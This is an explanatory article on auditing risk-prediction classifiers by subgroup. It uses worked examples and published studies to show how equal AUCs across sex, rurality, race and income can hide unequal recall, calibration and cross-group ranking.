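# Auditing a Risk-Prediction Classifier by Subgroup: Why One Overall AUC Can Hide Unequal Recall by Sex, Rurality, Race and Poverty

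## Risk scores, thresholds and the five measures

A risk-prediction classifier is a statistical model that estimates how likely each person in a population is to have a defined event, such as an emergency hospital visit in the next month. This estimate, the person's risk score, is usually a probability between 0 and 1, but is sometimes a rank or a point on a scale that represents a probability. Some of these models are regression equations with a few medical measurements, while others use machine learning on hundreds of administrative variables. A threshold turns the score into a classification. People who score at or above it are flagged, which changes what happens to them next.

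### What a flag does

Primary care practices in a Maryland state programme receive new risk scores for their patients every month. Hilltop Institute's *The Hilltop Pre-AH Model* (2026) describes the scores' purpose as helping care teams decide where to direct scarce care coordination. Maryland Department of Health's *The Hilltop Pre-AH Model* defines the predicted event as an avoidable hospital stay or emergency department visit in the next month, for any of ten conditions. The ranking needs no official cut-off, but a nurse who has time for thirty patients and works down from the top of the list sets a threshold at the thirtieth score.

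Hospitals use similar scores to plan discharges, and Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) describe the consequences in *KAISEN*. A flagged patient gets earlier follow-up with a primary care doctor, nursing visits at home, help with medication and remote monitoring. A high-risk patient whom the model misses goes home without this support, and an infection or medication problem can go unnoticed until the patient is readmitted or dies. A wrongly flagged patient takes nursing time that someone else needed.

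Outside health care, a flag can be much less welcome. Since 2016, the Department of Human Services (DHS) of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool on reports of possible child neglect that state law allows the county to either investigate or dismiss. The tool scores each report from 1 to 20. Under the rules in Allegheny County DHS (2024), the default is to investigate a report that scores 18 to 20 if the household has a child under 16, and to dismiss one that scores 1 to 12 if all the children are seven or older. Supervisors can and regularly do override either default.

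*Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023), co-written by two people who helped build the tool, describes what happens after an investigation is ordered. An investigator visits the home, talks to people such as teachers and relatives, and has 60 days to finish. The family may then face continued monitoring or compulsory services and, often as a last resort, a court may remove the child. If a report is dismissed, there is no investigation, which spares a family that had done nothing wrong but endangers a child who needed help.

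Allegheny County DHS's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, but the model was trained to predict whether a judge would order the child's removal from home in that time. Any measure of the tool's accuracy is therefore based on removals, and it reflects how well the tool predicts harm only as far as removal and harm coincide.

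IBTimes UK reported in November 2026 that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was also testing a model that picks welfare claims for review, with staff making all the decisions (*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*).

### The two-by-two table

Set a threshold, wait for the outcomes, and every person falls into one of four cells: flagged or not, event or no event. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give a real set of counts. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates before an operation how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. The event here is a fact still to be discovered and not something still to happen, but the arithmetic is the same. Of 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour, a base rate of 49%. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, the counts were these:

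| | Malignant (event) | Benign (no event) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score of 10% or more) | 414 true positives (TP) | 164 false positives (FP) | 578 |
| Not flagged | 20 false negatives (FN) | 296 true negatives (TN) | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Six measures come straight out of these four cells.

| Measure | Formula | ADNEX at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 414 / 434 = 95.4% |
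| Missed-case rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 20 / 434 = 4.6% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 164 / 460 = 35.7% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 414 / 578 = 71.6% |
| False omission rate | FN / (FN + TN) | 20 / 316 = 6.3% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.82 |

Recall, known as sensitivity in medical papers and the true positive rate elsewhere, is the share of true cases that the model flags. Precision, known as positive predictive value in medical papers, is the share of flagged people who turn out to be true cases. Both have the same numerator, but recall divides it by a column total (all true cases) and precision by a row total (everyone flagged). On the day, a doctor or caseworker has only the flag and doesn't yet know the outcome, so Van Calster and colleagues consider precision the more clinically relevant of the two.

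The missed-case rate and the false omission rate are easy to confuse because both count the same 20 missed women. The missed-case rate is the share of women with cancer who went unflagged, while the false omission rate is the share of unflagged women who had cancer. The two rates are close for ADNEX, but they differ widely when the event is rare. If 20 of 1,000 people have the event and a model flags 100 people, including 10 of those 20, its missed-case rate is 50%, but its false omission rate is 10 in 900, or about 1%.

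F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. If 2% of people have the event, a model that flags everyone has a recall of 100% and a precision of 2%. Their ordinary average is 51%, but F1 is about 4%. F1 also equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which leaves out true negatives. Its value changes with the base rate even when recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

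### The ROC curve and the AUC

Changing the threshold changes all four cells. At a lower threshold, the model catches more malignant tumours but also flags more benign ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis for every possible threshold. At a 10% threshold, ADNEX has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 36%, which gives one point on the curve. A threshold so high that it flags nobody is in the bottom left corner, and a threshold of zero, which flags everyone, is in the top right.

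The AUC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true case has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without the event. The ADNEX data contain 434 × 460 = 199,640 possible pairs of this kind. The model's AUC was 0.91, so the woman with the malignant tumour scored higher in roughly 182,000 of them. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a model that ranks every true case above everybody else has an AUC of 1.

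Why should an area equal a share of pairs? Line up all 894 women from the highest score to the lowest and draw the curve by walking down the line. Each woman with a malignant tumour moves the pen up by 1/434. Each woman with a benign one moves it right by 1/460, and that step adds a thin column to the area. The column's height is the share of malignant cases already passed, in other words the share who scored higher than this particular woman. Adding up the columns averages that share over all the women with benign tumours, which is the proportion of correctly ordered pairs. (Ties count as half.)

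The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the AUC, but no woman would then reach the 10% threshold, so all of them would be advised against advanced surgery.

### The Brier score and calibration

The Brier score uses the probabilities themselves. For each person, take the predicted probability, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and square the difference; the Brier score is the average over everybody:

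Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each patient's risk score and the outcome, coded 1 for a hospital admission and 0 for none. A patient with a score of 0.8 contributes 0.04 to the sum before averaging if admitted and 0.64 if not. Lower is better, and only perfect predictions score zero. A model that gives everyone the base rate p has a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is a natural baseline for comparison. This baseline is 0.25 when half of the patients have the event but 0.09 when one in ten does, so a lower Brier score may only reflect a rarer event.

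A model can have a poor Brier score because it ranks people badly or because it attaches the wrong probabilities to a good ranking. The second fault is poor calibration, where calibration means the agreement between predicted and observed risk. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of the people with a score of 20% have the event, and the same holds at 5% or 60%. To check this, analysts usually sort people by score into, say, ten equal groups and plot each group's average score against the share who had the event. If calibration is good, the points fall on the diagonal. Many papers summarize the plot with the expected calibration error, which is the average distance between prediction and observation, weighted by the size of each group.

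ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91, but the probabilities it gave women were generally too low. Its scores for the 894 women added up to about 353 expected malignancies, but there were 434, or 23% more. The plot showed underestimation across nearly the whole range of scores.

Van Calster and colleagues then corrected the probabilities with a simple recalibration. This stretched and shifted the scores without changing their order, so the AUC stayed the same. But at the 10% threshold, recall rose and precision fell, because women whose scores had been just below the threshold were now above it. Unlike the AUC and the Brier score, precision, recall and F1 can be calculated only after someone picks a threshold. Their values change with a new threshold, or with new scores under the old one.

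### What a subgroup audit is

All the figures so far describe the 894 women as a single body. A subgroup audit computes the same measures separately for each group of people, on data that the model did not learn from. In symbols, following Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, the AUC for group *a* is

AUC(*a*) = P(score of a true case > score of a non-case, given that both belong to group *a*)

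and precision, recall and the rest work the same way: discard everybody outside the group and fill in the two-by-two table again. Some audits add a cross-group AUC, which pairs a true case from one group with a non-case from another. *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* is one study that reports both versions. Computing several measures for each group matters, since two groups can share an AUC and still differ widely in recall.

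*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses an extreme example to show why performance should be measured separately for each group. A test set contains 90 people from group A and 10 from group B, and a system is right about everyone in A and wrong about everyone in B. Its overall accuracy is 90%. The paper calls measuring performance by group a "disaggregated evaluation" and avoids the word "audit", because in other industries an audit is an official examination, with agreed roles, that covers procedures and documents as well as outputs. The objection is fair, but the medical literature has largely settled on "audit" for the narrower exercise too.

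The test data must be unseen because a model partly memorises the people it learned from, so it performs better on them than it would on new people. Developers can set aside a random part of their own data or, better, test the model on people from another place or period. The makers of ADNEX built it on patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and the 894 women above joined a separate study between 2015 and 2019. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a 2026 study of deaths among intensive-care patients, set aside 9,806 patients for testing. The model's AUC was 0.90 overall, but 0.95 for patients aged 18 to 49 and 0.85 for those aged 80 or more.

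Outsiders sometimes ask for the same kind of breakdown and do not get it. In a written question in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the MP Ben Spencer asked how many benefit claims AI models had referred for investigation, and what the referral and outcome rates were by protected characteristic. The department answered that it does not use such models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, and gave no rates.

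Sex and race are the customary groups partly because medical researchers already report results by them. Barocas and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration requires separate clinical trial results by race, gender and age. Poverty and rurality matter because people who have little money or live far from a doctor tend to go less often, so a model has less data on them. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* describes an asthma study in which 41% of poorer children lacked relevant records, compared with 24% of better-off children, and the model made more errors for the poorer children.

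## Why two groups with the same AUC can have different recall

A hypothetical health service has 10,000 patients, 8,000 urban and 2,000 rural, and uses a model to predict emergency hospital admission over the next year. One patient in ten is admitted in each group, which makes 800 urban cases and 200 rural ones. On the model's arbitrary scale, the scores of urban patients who are not admitted follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of urban patients who are admitted follow a curve of the same shape with a mean of 1.5.

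Rural scores follow the same two curves shifted 0.47 lower, with means of −0.47 and 1.03. Incomplete records could cause such a shift. If the score rises with every diagnosis on file and rural patients see a doctor less often, a rural patient gets a lower score than an urban patient with the same illnesses.

### Equal AUC, unequal recall

With bell curves, the AUC has a simple formula. The difference between a random case's score and a random non-case's score follows a bell curve too, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of √2, and the AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

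AUC = Φ(1.5 / √2) = 0.856

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The rural calculation is identical, because the rural means are also 1.5 apart.

Now the health service sets a threshold of 1.28, which 10% of urban non-cases exceed, and applies it to everyone.

| | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 800 | 200 |
| True positives | 469 | 80 |
| False positives | 720 | 72 |
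| AUC | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| Recall | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Precision | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| F1 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

Recall is 19 points lower in the rural group. At the urban group's recall, the model would have found about 117 of the 200 rural cases instead of 80. The AUC is the same in both groups, and F1 differs by only two points because the rural group's higher precision largely offsets its lower recall. An auditor who checked only precision would conclude that the model works better for rural patients.

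The AUC is, in effect, recall averaged over thresholds set at each non-case's score. The rural AUC takes its thresholds from rural non-cases, whose scores are 0.47 too low, as are those of rural cases. The thresholds therefore fall by the same amount as the cases' scores, which cancels the shift and hides even a recall gap of this size. The health service uses a threshold of 1.28 for everybody, so the shift lowers recall for rural patients.

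### What a score of 1.28 means in each group

A score becomes a probability through the heights of the two curves. At a score *s*, the urban case curve is exp(1.5*s* − 1.125) times as high as the urban non-case curve. Since there is one case for every nine non-cases, the odds of admission are

odds = (1/9) × exp(1.5*s* − 1.125)

At a score of 1.28, the urban formula gives odds of about 0.25, or a risk of 20%. Suppose the developers used this formula to turn every patient's score into a probability. A rural patient who scores 1.28 would also be assigned a 20% risk. But that patient has the same standing among rural patients as someone who scores 1.75 has among urban patients. Putting 1.75 into the formula gives odds of 0.5, so the rural patient's true risk is 33%.

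The health service offers help to urban patients at a true risk of 20% or more but to rural patients only at 33% or more, although it believes it uses 20% for everyone. A rural patient whose true risk is 20% gets a predicted risk of 11% and is not offered help. This also explains the higher rural precision, because flagged rural patients are generally sicker than flagged urban patients.

The model is poorly calibrated for rural patients, and checking calibration by group shows this. Their predicted risks add up to about 121 admissions, but 200 occurred. For all 10,000 patients together, the predicted risks add up to 921 admissions, compared with 1,000 that occurred, which looks like a mild underestimate.

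The Brier score uses the predicted probabilities, but it also differs little between the groups, at 0.068 for urban patients and 0.072 for rural ones. A model that gave everyone the base rate of 10% would score 0.090. Most people in both groups have a low risk, so their predictions are off by only a percentage point or two, and squaring shrinks that error further. The errors are large only for the few people near or above the threshold.

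### How the pooled AUC is put together

The AUC for all 10,000 patients is 0.851, which does not reveal the problem even though it also compares rural people with urban people. The 1,000 cases and 9,000 non-cases form nine million pairs, which fall into four kinds.

| Case | Non-case | Share of all pairs | Share correctly ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | Urban | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% | 0.856 |
| Urban | Rural | 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% | 0.918 |
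| Rural | Urban | 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% | 0.767 |
| Rural | Rural | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% | 0.856 |

The pooled AUC is the sum of the last column weighted by the column before it. In general, for any number of groups,

pooled AUC = Σₐ Σ_b (group *a*'s share of cases) × (group *b*'s share of non-cases) × AUC(*a*, *b*)

where AUC(*a*, *b*) is the cross-group AUC, the probability that a case from *a* scores higher than a non-case from *b*. When *a* and *b* are the same group, it is the ordinary subgroup AUC. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, prove this identity for yes-or-no outcomes. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, prove the equivalent for survival models, which predict how soon an event will come.

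The shift changes the two middle rows of the table in opposite directions. Low rural scores make it harder to rank a rural case above an urban non-case (0.767 instead of 0.856) and easier to rank an urban case above a rural non-case (0.918). The two kinds of pair have equal weight here, so the effects mostly cancel. With a much larger shift that made rural scores a full point too low, rural recall would drop to 22%, but the pooled AUC would still be 0.84.

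But cancellation is not guaranteed, and the pooled AUC can be well outside the range of the subgroup values. Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools*, give an example where it is lower, using simulated data on depression in younger and older people. The model ranks perfectly within each age group, with an AUC of 1.00, but gives every younger person a higher score than every older one. Healthy younger people therefore rank above depressed older people, so the model misorders a quarter of all pairs of depressed and healthy people, and the pooled AUC is 0.75.

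The pooled AUC falls further with more groups. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) derive it for scores like these, which rank people perfectly within each group but rank people from different groups only by group identity. For *K* groups of equal size and equal base rate, the pooled AUC is ½ + 1/(2*K*), or 0.55 for ten groups.

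A difference in base rates can have the opposite effect and lift the pooled AUC above every subgroup AUC. For example, suppose 300 of 1,000 older people and 50 of 1,000 younger people have the event, and a model that uses only age group gives every older person a score of 0.30 and every younger person 0.05. Within each age group all the scores are tied, so the AUC is 0.5, no better than chance. But the pooled AUC is 0.72, because most of the cases are older and most of the non-cases are younger.

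The same thing happens in map data. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) gives a synthetic map on which a location's east–west position separates areas with many points from areas with few, with an AUC of 0.73. When the map is split into two parts, the AUCs within them are 0.47 and 0.50. The paper treats this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data vanishes or reverses within the parts. The danger for an auditor is that a model's overall AUC may mostly reflect differences between groups, when its users need it to tell patients apart within one group, such as the over-eighties on a geriatric ward.

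Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. A model can have the higher AUC in every group but the lower AUC overall. Movahhedrad and colleagues looked for such reversals in published data on 35 scores used to predict which of a language model's 11,019 answers were wrong. The answers came from four sets of questions, which served as the groups. Among the 595 possible pairs of scores, they found 66 in which one score had the higher AUC on all four sets but the lower AUC on some mixture of them. When they adjusted each score to have the same distribution in every group, all 66 reversals disappeared.

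That work concerns changing mixtures, which also matter for risk models. If a health service extends its model from a mostly urban region to a mostly rural one, the weights in the sum change, and the pooled AUC changes with them, even if nothing changes within either group.

### Which measures are averages of their subgroup values

Statisticians call a measure collapsible if its overall value is a weighted average of its values in the subgroups. Most measures in an audit are collapsible, each with its own weights.

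| Measure | Weight of each group | Urban | Rural | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | True cases | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| False positive rate | Non-cases | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Precision | Flagged people | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| F1 | Flagged people plus true cases | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Brier score | All people | 0.068 | 0.072 | 0.069 |
| AUC | None: cross-group pairs also count | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.851 |

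The AUC is the exception because it is calculated from pairs of people. *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (2025) notes that an individual patient has a squared error but no AUC. The Brier score is the average of those squared errors, so the overall score is an average of the group scores, weighted by group size. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) recommends the Brier score for that reason, along with log loss, a similar measure that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

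An advantage of a collapsible measure such as recall is that its pooled value always lies within the range of the subgroup values. If overall recall is 55%, either every group has a recall of 55% or at least one group does worse. But the larger group counts for more in the average, so the 19-point rural shortfall lowers overall recall by less than four points, from 58.6% to 54.9%. A developer could easily attribute that drop to an ordinary loss of accuracy on new data.

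The average of the subgroup AUCs is a different measure from the pooled AUC because it ignores every comparison between groups. Movahhedrad and colleagues therefore consider it appropriate only if people use the rankings separately within each group. An audit that reports "the AUC across groups" should specify which measure this is.

### ROC curves that cross

In the urban and rural example, the two groups have the same ROC curve, but the common threshold falls at a different point on it for each group. Two groups can also have equal AUCs but different curves, because curves of different shapes can have the same area under them.

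Another invented model scores men and women. Non-cases of both sexes have scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and male cases have a mean of 1.5, as before. Female cases have a mean of 1.19 and a standard deviation of only 0.5, perhaps because the warning signs that push a score very high are mostly found in men. The AUC is 0.856 for both sexes. At a threshold of 1.28, the false positive rate is 10% for both, but recall is 59% for men and 43% for women. At a threshold of 0.25, the false positive rate is 40% for both, but recall is higher for women, at 97% compared with 89% for men.

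The ROC curves cross at a false positive rate of 19%. The men's curve is higher to the left of that point and the women's is higher to the right, and these differences cancel out in the AUC. Which sex the model serves worse therefore depends on the threshold, and a service with few places to offer will use a high one.

The gap between women and men is harder to repair than the gap between rural and urban patients. Adding 0.47 to every rural score would give rural patients both the urban recall and the urban false positive rate. No rescaling of the women's scores would match both of the men's rates, because the model separates the most obvious cases from healthy patients less well among women than among men. A lower threshold could raise women's recall to 59%, but their false positive rate would then be 14%, compared with 10% for men.

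Education researchers often look for crossing curves with ABROCA, a measure Gardner and colleagues proposed. It is the total area between the two ROC curves, with every difference counted as positive so that none cancel. For the men and women above, it is about 0.06, although their AUCs are equal.

Chance alone produces an area between two curves, because random variation can push one curve above or below the other and every gap adds to the total. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated a model with a true AUC of 0.8 in each of two equally large groups, with no real difference between them. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 people in the test set, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. An ABROCA of 0.06 in a test set of 100 people would therefore not be evidence of a real difference. Plotting both curves and marking the threshold on each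 shows an auditor more, because it reveals whether the curves differ at the point where the service will use them.

### Cross-group AUC

If the subgroup AUC fails because it never compares people from different groups, an obvious remedy is to report the comparisons it leaves out. Kallus and Zhou propose this. For two groups there are two cross-group AUCs, and the difference between them shows which group's cases the model ranks too low relative to the other group. For bell-shaped scores, the cross-group AUC is

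AUC(*a*, *b*) = Φ( (mean of *a*'s cases − mean of *b*'s non-cases) / √(sum of the two variances) )

This is Φ(1.97/√2), or 0.918, for urban cases and rural non-cases, and Φ(1.03/√2), or 0.767, for rural cases and urban non-cases. The 15-point gap would alert an auditor who had seen no problem in the two equal subgroup AUCs.

Kallus and Zhou's clearest example is COMPAS, a score that American courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. After the news organisation ProPublica reported that its error rates differed by race, the company behind it defended the score partly by arguing that its AUC was similar for Black and white defendants. Kallus and Zhou trained their own model on the COMPAS data for 6,167 people, comparing defendants who did not reoffend within two years with those who committed a violent offence. The AUC within each race was slightly higher for Black defendants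 (0.74) than for white ones (0.70), but the cross-group values show that the model put Black defendants at a disadvantage. It ranked a white defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a violent Black reoffender in 81% of pairs, but ranked a Black defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a violent white reoffender in only 60%.

They found the same pattern, though much weaker, in a health data set. A model predicting ten-year risk of coronary heart disease for 4,658 people from the Framingham heart study had an AUC of 0.768 for both men and women. But a man who developed the disease ranked above a woman who did not in 79.5% of pairs, while a woman who developed it ranked above a man who did not in 73.7%. If a clinic used that ranking to allocate preventive care, women who needed it would lose places to men who did not more often than the reverse.

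A difference in cross-group AUCs isn't necessarily a fault in the model. If men really are at higher risk, an accurate model will give them higher scores, and that alone will make the cross-group AUCs differ. In the urban and rural example, suppose every curve stays the same but the rural base rate is 5.2% instead of 10%. The rural odds of admission are then half as high at every point on the curves. The urban formula, which gave rural patients half their true odds when the base rate was 10%, is now right, so the model is perfectly calibrated for both groups. Recall is still 59% and 40%, and the cross-group AUCs are still 0.92 and 0.77. Only the measures that depend on the base rate change, such as rural precision, which falls from 53% to about 36%.

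So neither recall nor the cross-group AUC can distinguish a score that is too low from one that is low and correct. That requires the base rates and a calibration check. Kallus and Zhou similarly concede that, when base rates differ, calling the disparity unfair assumes that cases from each group should face the same risk of misranking, regardless of how common they are. Many people hold this moral position about access to care, because a rural patient who is about to have an emergency needs care just as much even if few of her neighbours are about to have one.

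### One number per group

The number of cross-group AUCs grows quickly with the number of groups. Two groups need four values, including the two ordinary AUCs, while five racial categories need 25. Several researchers have looked for ways to reduce these values to one or two per group.

Kallus and Zhou offer a version of the AUC that compares one group's cases with non-cases from all groups. In the running example, it is 0.87 for urban cases and 0.78 for rural cases. Each value is the group's average recall when the threshold is set at the score of a non-case drawn at random from the whole population. Unlike the subgroup AUCs, these values average to the pooled AUC when weighted by each group's share of cases.

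Adler and colleagues use a similar measure that compares the group's cases only with non-cases from other groups. They also measure how often the group's non-cases rank below other groups' cases. Using both measures separates the harm of missing people who are ill from the harm of wrongly flagging people who are well. The study's depression model, which performed poorly overall, ranked depressed people from families with incomes under $20,000 above healthy people from other income groups 60% of the time, but it ranked healthy people from those families below depressed people from other income groups only 42% of the time. Poor people's scores were too high relative to everyone else's, which makes the model more likely to detect depression among them but also more likely to flag those who are healthy.

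Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose a more drastic simplification in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*. Their group-level AUC, or gAUC, is the share of pairs that the model orders correctly, counting every pair of one case and one non-case in which at least one person belongs to the group. They tested it on PREVENT, the American Heart Association's equations for predicting cardiovascular disease, using health records from across the United States. The test set had 166,088 people, of whom 2,934 later had a heart attack, stroke or similar event caused by narrowed arteries.

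Hispanic patients and others had nearly the same AUC, at 0.781 and 0.777, but their gAUCs were 0.710 and 0.785. Asian patients had the highest AUC of the three racial groups reported, at 0.785, but the lowest gAUC, at 0.710. For people with public insurance, the gAUC was higher than the AUC, at 0.825 compared with 0.676.

Wang and colleagues also calculated a survival version, the gCI, which compares people by who has an event first, and it gives the opposite result in each of these cases. Hispanic patients score 0.841 on it, better than the 0.775 of other patients. Asian patients score 0.840, and people with public insurance only 0.630. Fewer than 2% of the people had an event, so nearly every pair in both versions compares someone who had an event with someone who did not, and the two versions should agree closely. Unequal lengths of follow-up could make them differ, but it is hard to see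 why they would reverse the order so thoroughly. Until someone explains this, the PREVENT figures are good evidence that equal subgroup AUCs can coexist with large differences between groups, but they don't reliably show which patients the equations rank badly.

Another weakness of the gAUC is that it merges the two directions of comparison, which Wang and colleagues present as an advantage for simplicity. In the urban and rural example, it combines cases that rank too low with non-cases that also rank too low, so the gains again offset the losses. The gAUC is 0.851 for urban patients and 0.844 for rural ones, so a measure designed to reveal cross-group differences reduces a 15-point gap to less than one point. Comparing each group's cases with all non-cases is just as simple and shows a gap of 8 points. Wang and colleagues also warn against using the gAUC in place of a detailed analysis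 of errors in each subgroup.

### What the AUC remains good for

The subgroup AUC measures only how well the scores separate cases from non-cases within the group. That is less than people often suppose, but it is sometimes what matters. Suppose the rural clinics in the example had their own nurse, who worked down a list of rural patients only. The shift of 0.47 would then do no harm, because it would not change the order of the list. If she had time for the top 15% of her patients, as the urban service does, she would reach 59% of the rural cases, the same share as in the city. Maryland's practices rank their own patients each month, which is closer to this situation than to one common threshold for the state.

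A low AUC in one group is also serious, because it means that the model has less information about these people or uses it less well, and neither a new threshold nor recalibration will improve the ranking. When recall differs but AUC is equal, the problem may be easier to fix. The model ranks people equally well within each group, and the difference in recall may come only from where the threshold falls.

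The AUC suits the early stages of a project because it needs no threshold. At that point, developers are comparing candidate models on the same people, and nobody has decided how many patients the service can help. Van Calster and colleagues, who reviewed 32 performance measures, still call the AUC essential to report. They also ask for a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness, and a plot of the predicted probabilities of cases and non-cases. If that last plot were drawn separately for urban and rural patients, it would show the problem in this example as two identical pairs of humps, with one pair further to the left.

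## What published audits have found

Audits of real models also find groups with similar AUCs but unequal recall. The evidence is less clear than in an idealized example with two bell curves, because some researchers compare groups only by AUC and others report recall for groups with very few true cases.

### Sex

Two audits from 2025 found that models ranked risk more accurately among women than among men. Gaur, Vitale and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening*, tested models that estimate cancer risk from chest scans of heavy smokers. They used 5,911 scans, 581 of them malignant, from 3,492 people in an American screening trial. Sybil, a deep learning model that reads the whole scan, had an AUC of 0.88 for women (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 0.90) and 0.81 for men (0.78 to 0.84). About 10% of scans were malignant for each sex,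 and the clinical risk factors on record did not explain the difference in AUC.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating 10-Year Cardiovascular Disease Risk in Primary Prevention*, used British primary care records of 469,496 patients aged 40 to 85. Their test set had 711,052 records because one patient could contribute several ten-year periods. The AUC was 0.78 for women and 0.74 for men, and the gap was almost the same in a separate set of London practices. The Brier score was also better for women (0.091, compared with 0.130 for men), although a rarer event lowers that score by itself. Liu and colleagues classed men as high-risk at a predicted risk of 40% or more and women at 34% or more, so recall for each sex would depend on its threshold as well as on how well the model ranked patients.

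Models performed worse for women than for men in a much smaller study of people recovering from alcohol use disorder. Wyant, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting alcohol lapse risk up to two weeks in advance*, followed 151 people in Madison, Wisconsin, who answered short questions on a smartphone four times a day for up to three months. The models predicted whether a person would drink during a given 24-hour window. When the window began immediately, the AUC was 0.04 lower for women (95% credible interval 0.03 to 0.06). When it began two weeks later, the AUC was 0.10 lower (0.07 to 0.13).

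Wyant and colleagues advise against applying a threshold to these scores. They want an app to tell people their risk whether it is high or low. Without a threshold, no one is flagged, so recall can't be compared across subgroups.

Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, compared recall by sex. They used data from 755,322 outpatient visits to UMass Memorial Health, a Massachusetts hospital system, to predict suicide attempts within 90 days. An attempt followed only 1,141 visits, or 0.15%. They trained models on primary care or mental health visits, tested each on both kinds, and flagged scores of 0.5 or more. In three of the four combinations, recall for one sex was less than 70% of recall for the other. In the fourth, it was 85%. These ratios do not show which sex had lower recall.

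In the same study, a model trained on mental health visits had an AUC of 0.79 in primary care but a recall of zero. It ranked patients reasonably well, but all 151 primary care visits that preceded an attempt scored below 0.5, so it flagged none of them.

An older diabetes model had a higher AUC for one sex but higher recall for the other. Lim, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning Approaches for Type 2 Diabetes Prediction and Care Management*, predicted which people with prediabetes would develop diabetes, and updated the prediction after every hospital or clinic encounter. The AUC, recall and false positive rate below are averages over several prediction times.

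| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters in the test set | 48,480 | 28,842 |
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Brier score | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Recall | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Average predicted risk within two years | 7% | 11% |

On AUC and Brier score the model looks better for women. Yet its missed-case rate is 37% for women and 25% for men.

Modelling the scores as bell curves closely reproduces these figures. A recall of 75% and a false positive rate of 30% imply that the average male case scores 1.20 standard deviations above the average male non-case, giving an AUC of 0.80. The women's figures imply a distance of 1.33 and an AUC of 0.83. If a lower threshold raised the women's false positive rate to 30%, their recall would be about 79%, higher than the men's. This is only a rough check, but it suggests the recall gap comes from where the threshold falls, as in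 the urban and rural example. The table does not show how many women and men actually developed diabetes, so the women's lower scores may be correct.

Lim and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Diabetes followed about 5,000 of the 77,322 test encounters, so a 12-point gap would be far larger than chance usually produces if the encounters were independent. They are not, because one patient can contribute many encounters.

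### Rurality

Only two of the audits discussed here separate rural from urban patients, and both predate 2025. The earlier one, from Indiana, is *Predicting COVID-19–Related Health Care Resource Utilization Across a Statewide Patient Population* (Kasturi, Park and colleagues, 2021). It used records from a network of 93 hospitals to build two models that predict which people diagnosed with COVID-19 would need a hospital bed, one for the first week after diagnosis and one for the first six weeks.

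The data covered 96,026 patients, of whom 80% lived in urban areas and 18% in rural ones. The researchers trained the models on four fifths of the patients and tested them on the rest. In the test set, the one-week model had an AUC of 0.89, a precision of 75% and a recall of 52.5% (95% confidence interval 50.9% to 54.1%). The abstract gives a recall of about 90%, but that figure fits the model's specificity, the share of non-cases it left unflagged. The article does not report the classification threshold.

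The one-week model had no significant difference in AUC, precision, specificity or accuracy between urban and rural patients. But recall and F1 were significantly lower for rural patients, which an audit of AUC alone would have missed.

The main tables give the direction of each significant difference but not its size. A fifth of the hospitalised patients is about 650 rural and 3,000 urban cases. With that many cases, a recall gap below about four percentage points would not usually be significant, so the observed gap was probably at least that large.

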